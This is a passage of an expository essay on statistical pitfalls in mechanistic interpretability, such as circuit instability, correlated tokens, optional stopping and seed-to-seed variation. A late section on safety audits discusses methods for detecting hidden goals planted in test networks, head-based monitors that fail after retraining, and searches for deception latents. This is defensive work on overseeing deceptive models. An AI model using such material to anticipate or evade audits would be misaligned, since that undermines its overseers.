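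Two circuits with 25 edges each that share 18 agree on 72% of their edges, but their index is only 18/32 = 0.56. The edges they disagree on also probably differ little in importance. Suppose the 30th and 31st edges in the true ranking have mean effects of 0.100 and 0.098, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 prompts, each mean has a standard error of 0.005. If the two effects vary independently, their difference has a standard error of 0.007, and the wrong edge ranks higher about 39% of the time. An edge with a mean effect of 0.15 would almost never drop out. Because of the cutoff, a tiny error in a score can add or remove an edge, and losing one edge can disconnect others that depended on it.

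This explains why circuits can vary a lot even when the scores are precise, but not why bootstrapping produced so much more variation than new data. In theory, the two should produce about the same variation, because averages over bootstrap resamples and over new datasets of the same size both have a standard error of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. But on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts, and the circuits from new datasets on only 15%. Resampling the same prompts shouldn't quadruple the error rate, so the original and new datasets probably differed in size or content. Méloux and colleagues took the original prompts from an existing dataset and made the new ones with a generator, and they don't state how many prompts they used. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence about sampling error.

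The averages also cover different combinations of model and task. Those for the bootstrap and new datasets include eight combinations, but the one for paraphrases includes only five, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On those five, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. One of the other three is GPT-2 small on the agreement task, where every circuit consisted of the same single edge.

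### Changing the method instead of the prompts

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the version of EAP, the way scores were combined across prompts, and what replaced an activation. For each task, they compared the resulting circuits with a median circuit. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the index fell as low as 0.071, which corresponds to circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge (1/14). Both circuits disagreed with the full network on 69% of prompts, and the difference between them isn't very informative when neither reproduces the behaviour.

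Even lower values appear in the appendix, but the index is hard to interpret when circuits differ in size. One value is 0.016, for a circuit of 448 edges compared with a median circuit of seven. This is the highest value possible for those sizes (7/448), so the large circuit must include all of the small one. Another is 0.000, for GPT-2 small on the agreement task, where a circuit of 21 edges did not include the single edge that most other settings selected. But the two circuits disagreed with the full network at similar rates (5% and 6%).

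The sensitivity to settings remains a problem however many prompts are used. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. A researcher who reports one circuit has chosen it from many, usually without describing the others.

*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes reporting the share of settings under which each edge enters the circuit. The share is useful, but it depends on which settings the researcher tries, and the paper warns against reading it as a probability. An edge that appears under 90% of settings does not have a 90% chance of being important, particularly if most of those settings are small variations on one method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the cutoff more directly by repeating the search under 1,000 random deletions and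 including a component only if it appears often enough, leaving borderline cases undecided. The resulting circuits for image classifiers were very stable across 40 repetitions of the whole procedure. Some of that stability comes from leaving out components that would have varied between repetitions, which seems fine as long as readers know that an omitted component may still matter.

Better scoring also helps. EAP-IG weights every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt equally, although an activation may change mostly in a few of those steps. Wu and colleagues weight each step by how much the activation changes in it. They drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that their method's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's. Part of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found is therefore specific to EAP-IG.

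### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A low overlap could mean that a network does the same task in different ways on different prompts, or that several sets of edges describe a single way of doing it about equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. In their copying task, the network reads a series of unrelated words, then sees the first five again, and has to produce the word that came next. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture weighted by frequency. They drew three datasets for each of the five conditions and ran an automated circuit search on each dataset in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

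Circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the confidence interval for this gap excluded zero in every model. Someone who looked only at the edges could conclude that the networks process rare and common words differently.

The researchers then took the edges that appeared in every condition and added those that the search had selected for only one band. The added edges improved performance on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas edges specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test could have missed advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points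 of accuracy, depending on the model. But the same methods found a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules, so the negative result isn't just a failure of the test.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion from a similar pattern calls for more caution. They found circuits for single prompts and compared them across templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. They infer that the network uses separate circuits for different phrasings, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because the number of phrasings is unlimited. The copying experiment shows that overlap alone can't establish this. They also describe one case in which patching a circuit from one sentence, meant to encourage plural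 verbs, made the network favour singular verbs in another. That is better evidence, but a convincing test would evaluate each template's circuit on all the other templates, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for frequency bands.

In either case, scores from the same template resemble each other more than scores from different templates. The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ assumes independent observations, so it gives too small a standard error for a claim about new templates.

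### How 10,000 tokens can carry the information of 165

The *unit of replication* is what a researcher must sample anew for an observation to count as independent. In interpretability, it could be a token, a prompt, a template or a training run, depending on the claim. Tokens are often the worst choice, though they are the most tempting because there are so many of them.

Paul Bogdan describes an experiment in *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* (2025), a LessWrong post. He had a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answer 50 multiple-choice questions, and stored the residual stream at layer 10 for every token of every response, which gave more than 10,000 vectors. He then trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a vector came from. On held-out tokens, it was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The accuracy was so high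 that Bogdan worried about an error, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

The classifier could do this because neighbouring tokens have similar vectors, and a random split puts some neighbours in the training set and others in the test set. Similarly, a probe trained to predict from a single token whether the response ends in a correct answer could learn to identify each response and memorise whether it was correct. It would then do very well on held-out tokens from those responses but might be useless on a new question. Holding out whole responses prevents this. Bogdan also mentions a cruder method he once used, keeping only one token per response.

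The same dependence distorts standard errors. Suppose each response has $m$ tokens, each measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two tokens from the same response have a correlation of $r$. The variance of one response's average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)r\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. It shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent tokens. Dividing the total number of tokens by it gives the *effective sample size*. For 50 responses of 200 tokens with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.3 = 60.7$, so the 10,000 tokens carry as much information about the mean as $10{,}000/60.7 \approx 165$ independent ones. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

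| Correlation within a response | Design effect | Effective sample size | True standard error ÷ naive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 3,344 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 478 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 60.7 | 165 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 14.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which few researchers would notice, cuts the effective sample size by two thirds. With a correlation of 0.3, longer responses hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.3 ≈ 167 however many tokens each response has.

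The error can easily produce a false positive. Suppose an SAE latent's activation differs from some reference value by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Treating the 10,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.01 and a p-value of about 0.003. With the correct standard error of 0.078, the p-value is about 0.70.

We can't infer $r$ from Bogdan's 90%, because a classifier can combine small differences across all the dimensions of the residual stream, while $r$ describes one particular measurement. It could be 0.3 for one latent and close to zero for another. There is usually no need to estimate $r$, since a researcher can average the tokens within each response and apply the ordinary formula to the 50 averages. This gives the right standard error whatever the correlation is, and it doesn't assume that every pair of tokens is equally correlated, which would be unrealistic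 for text.

Bogdan and his colleagues tested whether two measures of how sentences influence each other agreed, using 20 responses with 1,000 to 40,000 pairs of values each. Pooling the pairs would have given a tiny p-value by treating more than 100,000 points as if they were independent. They instead calculated one correlation per response and found that 18 of the 20 were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, the probability of 18 or more positives would be about 0.0002. If only 11 had been positive, the probability of at least that many would have been 0.41, but the pooled p-value could still have been tiny.

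For prompts made from templates, what counts as one observation depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues generated their 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. If the claim covers only those templates, each sentence with new names and places is a new observation, and the sample is very large. The sample is the 15 templates if the claim is about indirect objects in English sentences of this general kind. Even if the correlation between sentences from the same template is only 0.1, the 100,000 sentences provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

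### Collecting more prompts and looking again

Bogdan suggests that interpretability researchers who get a p-value like 0.02 collect more data and aim for one below 0.001. In a study with 80% power, only about a quarter of the p-values below 0.05 lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and about two fifths are below 0.001, so a paper in which most of the significant results are just below the cutoff is suspicious. He also cites replication attempts in psychology, where 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. More data is usually easy to collect in interpretability, whereas psychologists may have to recruit more volunteers. If the effect is as large as first estimated, going from 0.02 to 0.001 takes only about twice as many prompts.

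This is good advice for independent prompts, but it involves looking at the data more than once. A researcher who checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has several chances of a false positive. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a false positive is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and 19% with ten. Bogdan's estimate of about 12% for someone who checks after every observation up to 100 is too low. For normally distributed data with a known standard deviation, the probability is about 37%. A stricter cutoff solves the problem, as he says, but it has to match the number of looks. A cutoff of 0.01 keeps the overall false positive rate below 5% for ten evenly spaced looks, but not for 100.

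It would be more convenient to have an interval that stays valid no matter how often the researcher looks. Asiaee adapts such intervals to interpretability. The estimand is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\left[Y(X, I)\right]$$

where $X$ is an input from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, $Y$ is the share of the lost performance that the patch restores, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

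The mathematics relies on the bounds, but they also change the estimand. If a patch restores 30% of the performance on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the mean effect is zero, but the mean of the clipped scores is 0.15. Clipping probably matters less for the circuits that Asiaee tests, which restore nearly all of the performance.

The simplest interval for a bounded score comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample average lies within

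$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. This holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1 and any sample size. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 prompts, the half-width is 0.030. But the guarantee applies to a single look at a sample size that the researcher fixed in advance.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that *all* contain the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. The researcher can then stop at any time, for any reason. One way to build it is to divide the allowed error $\delta$ among all possible looks, with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ for the look after $n$ prompts. These amounts sum to $\delta$ over infinitely many looks. At 2,000 prompts, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta_n$ in Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 0.070, so allowing unlimited looks makes the interval a little more than twice as wide.

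Hoeffding's formula ignores how much the scores vary, so its interval is wider than necessary when nearly all of them are close to 1. *Betting intervals* are narrower in that case. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true mean is $m$. After each prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the mean is $m$, the game is fair, and the probability of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. So if the gambler reaches $20, the researcher can rule out $m$. The interval consists of all the values that are not ruled out.

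Suppose a patch restores everything on every prompt, and the researcher wants to rule out a mean of 0.90. Asiaee limits $\lambda$ to between −0.5 and 0.5, so each prompt multiplies the money by at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.05$. Since $1.05^{62} \approx 20.6$, ruling out 0.90 takes at least 62 prompts. In Asiaee's experiments with an image classifier, a perfect match needed 64, because the bets start at zero and take a few rounds to reach the limit.

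Asiaee then tested circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small:

| Heads in the circuit | Mean recovery | Prompts to certify at least 0.90 | Prompts to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With Hoeffding's method, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 prompts to reach the 0.90 threshold, and the three-head circuit did not reach it within 2,000. The betting method makes it practical to certify a circuit even when each run takes a lot of compute.

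But the certificates are little help in deciding which circuit is right. At the 0.90 threshold, the smallest circuit, which consists of the three name movers, passes after 110 prompts, and a circuit of 13 heads passes after 102. That gap reflects a difference of 0.008 in mean recovery, and even a perfect circuit would have needed more than 60 prompts. Restoring the name movers' clean activations also restores the effects of the earlier computations that produced them, so a recovery of 96% doesn't show that the other heads are unnecessary. Nor does it show that the name movers are indispensable, since ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 5%. Both numbers can be accurate because they estimate different things. The guarantee also applies only to a circuit that the researcher chose beforehand, not to the best of many candidates on the same prompts.

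Asiaee checked the intervals in simulations of 500 runs each. The paper reports that betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% to 100% of runs, which it describes as at or above the nominal level. The 93.0% comes from intervals with a nominal level of 90%. At a nominal level of 95%, the lowest coverage was 96.6%, in the hardest test, where the researcher checks after every ten samples and stops as soon as the interval excludes a chosen value.

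The framework also lets a researcher focus on interventions that seem likely to break a circuit. Suppose the circuit fails on 10% of interventions, and the researcher draws 70% of the runs from the original distribution and 30% from known failures. The circuit now fails in $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 = 37\%$ of the runs. Giving each failure a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 brings the estimate back to 10%, so the estimand stays the same. But focusing on failures took more samples in Asiaee's comparison. Certifying a borderline case took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary random sampling and 3,800 with a sampler that kept updating on past failures.

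All of these intervals assume that the researcher draws each input independently from the distribution in the claim, so none of them protects against dependence. If Asiaee's prompts came from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, the 102 prompts include several from most templates, and a claim about new templates has at most 15 independent observations behind it. Suppose patching restored nothing on a tenth of all templates and everything on the rest, so that the mean was exactly 0.90. A random sample of 15 templates would include none of the templates where patching fails 21% of the time, since $0.9^{15} = 0.21$. Perfect recovery on all 15 would therefore not establish a mean above 0.90 with 95% confidence, which would take perfect recovery on at least 29 templates.

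## Training seeds and claims about more than one network

A million prompts run on one trained network give a sample size of one for a claim about an architecture or a training recipe. Suppose a researcher ablates all the attention heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small on a million prompts and finds that the logit difference falls by 0.80 on average, with a standard error of 0.001. If OpenAI had trained the network from another seed, the average might have been 0.5 or 1.1.

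*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) calls a single trained network an *artifact* and the process that produced it a *procedure*. The procedure consists of the architecture, the training data, the method of choosing starting weights and the loss function.

### How variation between seeds and inputs adds up

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ networks from different seeds and measures the same effect in each of them on the same $n$ inputs. The effect in network $s$ on input $i$ is

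$$Y_{si} = \mu + a_s + b_i + c_{si}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all seeds and inputs, $a_s$ is how far network $s$ lies from that mean, and $b_i$ is how far input $i$ does. The *interaction* $c_{si}$ is whatever remains, for instance when one prompt has an unusually large effect in one particular network. If the researcher draws the seeds and the inputs at random and independently, the variance of the overall average is

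$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{interaction}}^2}{Sn}$$

and the standard error is its square root. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.3, 1 and 0.5 logits. One seed with 10,000 inputs gives a variance of 0.09 + 0.0001 + 0.000025, so the standard error is 0.30. Five seeds with 1,000 inputs give 0.018 + 0.001 + 0.00005, and a standard error of 0.14:

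| Seeds | Inputs | Measurements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.138 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.068 |

For a claim about the training procedure, 500 measurements spread over five networks give a smaller standard error than a million on one network. But a researcher with one network and 10,000 inputs would normally calculate the standard error as $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.011$. This is correct for a claim about that network, but about 27 times too small for a claim about the procedure. The researcher could not detect the problem from the data, because estimating $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ requires more than one network.

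Five seeds are still a small sample. A 95% confidence interval from five seeds extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, which is about 0.38 logits here. With two seeds the multiplier is 12.7, so two networks that agree closely are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues worked with BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. They trained 25 copies that differed in their starting weights and the order of the training data, and each took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. To analyse them, they developed the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which resamples networks and test examples together:

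1. Score every network on every example, and put the scores in a table with a row for each example and a column for each network.
2. Draw rows at random with replacement, as many as the table has.
3. Draw columns in the same way, independently of the rows.
4. Average the scores where the drawn rows and columns meet, counting repeats.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the standard error.

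To test whether one procedure beats another, the researcher calculates the difference between their results in each resample. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the other procedure does better. If both versions of a network started from the same seed, the researcher draws the same seeds for both procedures, so any effect of the seed that the two versions share cancels out in the difference.

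The main example from Sellam and colleagues is gender bias. BERT-based systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to tend to match pronouns to occupations by stereotype, which they measured as a correlation with employment statistics over 60 occupations. They compared two remedies, training briefly on text with swapped pronouns at the end and training on such text from the start. The correlation was 0.256 with brief training and 0.192 with full training. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the networks, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The evidence looked strong only when they treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest.

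These p-values roughly fit the variance formula. If the errors are normally distributed, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.027 for networks and 0.041 for occupations, which combine to 0.050. The p-value of 0.132 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.057, and interaction between networks and occupations could account for some of the difference.

The seed alone can also produce a significant difference. Two of the original networks, seeds 0 and 1, had bias correlations of 0.368 and 0.571 (p = 0.009 for the difference). A researcher who had applied a remedy to one and compared it with the other could easily have attributed the difference to the remedy.

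The method needs a reasonable number of networks. With five, the bootstrap underestimates the seeds' contribution to the standard error by about 11% on average. With only one, every resample contains the same network, so the standard error includes only the uncertainty from the inputs, and nothing in the output shows that the uncertainty from the seeds is missing.

### More networks to test

BERT doesn't continue text as GPT-2 does, so interpretability researchers needed other networks. A 2021 project called Mistral released five GPT-2 networks at each of two sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to Pythia, a family of open models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, there are ten seeds per size, each with 154 saved checkpoints. Researchers can therefore check whether a unit's behaviour recurs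 across seeds, and when it develops, without training any networks themselves.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly similar across seeds, but the answers to individual questions differed. Agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 at the end of training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In terms of the formula, the variance between seeds is small and the interaction is large. Two of the ten largest networks were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training error. Someone with only one of those two networks could not have known that it was unusual.

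Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the nine new seeds at four of these sizes to study heads that attend to the previous token. In every size and seed, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their location was less consistent, and in the smallest network the strongest one was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Trott also found that the heads developed slightly earlier in larger networks. That comparison includes 36 training runs but only four sizes, so it is weaker evidence about size than the number of runs suggests.

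*Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, says that most circuit analysis covers a single network, and often a single checkpoint. It cites a finding that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word are in different layers in networks trained from different seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked heads of this kind through all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia networks.

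### Neuron 512 has no counterpart

The variance formula requires the same measurement in every network. That is easy for the logit difference or the effect of ablating a whole layer, but a neuron's index doesn't identify a corresponding neuron in another network. Swapping neurons 512 and 9 in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged, and training doesn't favor one index over another for a given role. Averaging "the effect of neuron 512" over five seeds would therefore average the effects of five unrelated neurons. The same problem applies to heads within a layer.

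Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested whether *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, appear in the same positions when a network is retrained. They trained a 12-layer network with 144 heads three times. The attention heads and neurons started from the same random weights each time, and only the token embeddings, data order and tokenizer differed. Across the three runs, 12 heads qualified as induction heads, and no two runs had one in the same position. This is consistent with chance, since two random sets of four heads out of 144 would share only 0.11 heads on average. The correlation between the runs' scores for the 144 heads was also just 0.01, so a head's position in one run was no help in finding its counterpart in another.

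Induction heads appear in different positions when networks are trained from scratch, but they can keep their positions through further training. Fittschen and colleagues trained a network on English, replaced its embeddings, and then trained it further three times with different seeds. The three resulting sets of induction heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.83, and the heads common to all three were those from the first stage.

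### Matching neurons and heads across networks

To compare units across training runs, researchers have to match them by what they do. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for the Mistral networks. They ran 100 million tokens through five networks and calculated the correlation between each neuron's activations in one network and those of every neuron in the other four. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good even if no neuron has a true counterpart, so they subtracted a baseline. For neuron $i$, the *excess correlation* is

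$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one of that network's layers. The mixtures carry about the same information as the neurons, so a high excess means that the match is with one specific neuron.

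Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron "universal" if its excess correlation was above 0.5. By this definition, 1.3% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304), 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtracted baseline can affect comparisons between networks of different sizes. A larger network offers more candidates, which tends to raise the baseline. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so the number of candidates can't fully explain why their shares differ.

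The 100 million tokens make each correlation very precise, but the evidence for universality still comes from only five networks. A neuron with a counterpart in only 47% of training runs would have one in all four of the other networks about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4 = 0.049$. The low share of matching neurons also doesn't show that the networks work differently, because they could represent the same information with different combinations of neurons. The neurons that do match seem to matter, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 networks, found that ablating such neurons significantly increased the prediction error.

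Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads instead. They trained 26 architectures, most of them 50 times and the GPT-2 small versions five times. They compared each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts with those of the heads in the same layer of another run, took the highest similarity, and averaged these values over the runs. In an eight-layer architecture, the average was close to 1.0 in the most stable layer and 0.70 in the least stable layer, which was near the middle of the network. Training with AdamW, a common method that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper networks more similar across seeds with almost no change in performance. So $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ depends on the training recipe, and an estimate from one recipe may not apply to another.

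The 0.70 includes similarity that even unrelated heads would have, so it doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. Unrelated heads have some similarity because attention weights are never negative and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Taking the best of eight raises it further, and Bali and colleagues did not subtract a baseline for this. They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured it on a different scale, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

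Units that match well across networks don't necessarily have the same effects. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) predicted the effects of ablating ten components in a small transformer. The predictions had a correlation above 0.999 with the measured effects in the network they came from, but they failed in networks trained from other seeds, even after a search for the best alignment between the networks. Networks trained from different seeds agree more on a coarser scale. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), small language models trained from four seeds developed very similar large-scale internal structure, although some details differed.

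### The seed of the network and the seed of the SAE

In papers on SAEs, "seed dependence" usually refers to differences between SAEs trained with different seeds on the same network. Any disagreement therefore comes from the measuring tool rather than from differences between networks.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. Each SAE has one set of directions for detecting latents and another for rebuilding the activation. For each set, they paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with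 a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10.

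An SAE can lack a match for another SAE's latent and still capture the same information. Suppose one SAE has latents along three perpendicular axes, and another has a latent that points equally along all three. That latent's cosine similarity with each axis is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so it counts as unmatched, although the three latents together can reproduce it exactly.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Many latents recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity, and this still did much less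 damage to the network's predictions. As a group, the unstable latents occupied similar regions of activation space in different SAEs. But the effective dimension of these regions was about 60% of that of the whole space, so some overlap is likely by chance.

The share of matching latents varies widely between studies. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports only 1.1% to 3.9%, counting two latents as a match only if they are each other's nearest neighbour and have a similarity of at least 0.7. The paper attributes the low rate to having eight times as many latents as the width of the layer. That seems doubtful, because Gerasimov and colleagues used about 21 times the width and still found that 75% matched, and switching to one-to-one matching barely changed which of their latents matched. The amount of training may matter more, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs shared more latents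 the longer they trained.

"Stable across seeds" can also refer to the random seeds used in the search for a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, all 40 repetitions of the search used the same trained network, so their close agreement doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same circuit.

### Do seeds matter for a safety audit?

A safety auditor could object that it doesn't matter what a network from another seed would have done, because the audit concerns only the one set of weights being deployed. Trott considers a similar objection, that interpretability describes individual cases, and replies that the field mostly aims for general mechanisms. That is a fair description of the research, but it doesn't answer the auditor, who may not share that aim.

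The objection holds for claims about how the audited network behaves on a stated distribution of inputs, such as "Ablating this head stops this network from revealing passwords." The network is fixed, so its $a_s$ is part of what the auditor wants to measure, and the relevant standard error in the earlier example is 0.011 rather than 0.30.

The objection fails when the auditor relies on evidence from other networks. Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals worked on a test network in which researchers had planted such a goal. An auditor who trusts the method on the deployed network is making a claim about how well it works across networks, so the sample size is the number of test networks, however many prompts each received. Three successes in three test networks are compatible with a success rate of 37%, because a method with that rate would succeed on all three about 5% of the time ($0.37^3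 \approx 0.05$). The same applies to a developer's claim that a type of safety training removes a behaviour, if the developer intends to use that training on the next model.

Retraining also limits how long an audit stays valid. The results of Fittschen and colleagues suggest that important heads may stay in place if the developer only continues training the audited network, but a monitor that reads particular heads would be useless on a network trained from scratch. The auditor could search for the relevant heads again, and Trott discusses the argument that automated tools make general findings less necessary. Searches that take little compute remove much of the need to know in advance where a circuit will be, but the auditor still has to know how reliably the search works on new networks.

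The seed of an SAE matters even if the auditor cares about only one network. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in a single SAE has weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception, because another SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed might have such a latent. Training several SAEs is feasible for many audits.

Training several copies of a leading model is too expensive, so the variation between training seeds, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is unknown for most of the networks that auditors care about. Small networks are much cheaper to train. Fittschen and colleagues trained networks with 127 million parameters on 100 million words, which took about 40 minutes per network on a single GPU. A lab could test a detection method on dozens of networks this size, but it would still have to argue that the results carry over to a network thousands of times larger.

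## Why the hypothesis of zero effect is almost always false, and what effect sizes add

The usual null hypothesis is that a unit's mean effect is exactly zero, whether the sample consists of prompts or of training runs. For most units this is false, and a researcher can know that before running any prompts. Almost every unit feeds into the output through additions, multiplications and smooth functions, so changing its activation changes the logits at least slightly. The mean effect would then be zero only if the positive and negative effects cancelled exactly. In a network built from functions as smooth as GPT-2's, the probability of this is zero when the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Training isn't a random draw, but it has no mechanism for balancing effects that precisely.

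Whether a test detects the effect depends on the number of prompts. The test statistic $z$ is the observed mean $\bar{x}$ divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\bar{x}}{s}\sqrt{n}$$

If the true mean isn't zero, $z$ tends to grow with $\sqrt{n}$ and eventually passes any cutoff. For a head with a mean effect of 0.01 logits and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, $z$ reaches 1.96, the cutoff for p = 0.05, at about 1,540 prompts. With a mean effect of 0.001 logits, it would take about 154,000 prompts.

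Psychologists have long known about this problem. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) argued that two groups of people can have exactly the same average on a trait only if all its causes have equal averages in both groups, or if the differences cancel out exactly. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota school students, 91% of the pairs among 45 variables, such as birth order and interest in woodworking, had a statistically significant relationship. Meehl worried mainly that, with enough data, even a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of an effect has about a one in two chance of a significant success. The same applies to a prediction that a certain attention head raises the logit difference.

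In his 1994 article *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, Cohen called the claim of zero effect the "nil hypothesis". He joked that it could be true only in the "bowels of a computer processor" running a simulation, and that even there a stray electron might make it false. Neural networks run on computer processors too, but simulations turn out to be a particularly bad place to test this hypothesis.

White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, give two reasons. A researcher who changes an assumption in a simulation already knows that the change affects the results, and also chooses the number of runs, which determines the p-value. In one of their examples, the developers of a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed compared three formulas for how many prey a lobster catches. With about 24,000 runs the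 difference was highly significant ($F = 67.5$), but that $F$ statistic implies that the choice of formula explained only about 0.6% of the variation. The developers disregarded the test, compared the results by eye and concluded that the formula mattered little. White and colleagues would have preferred a measured effect size and a threshold set beforehand. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, makes a similar case for social science simulations.

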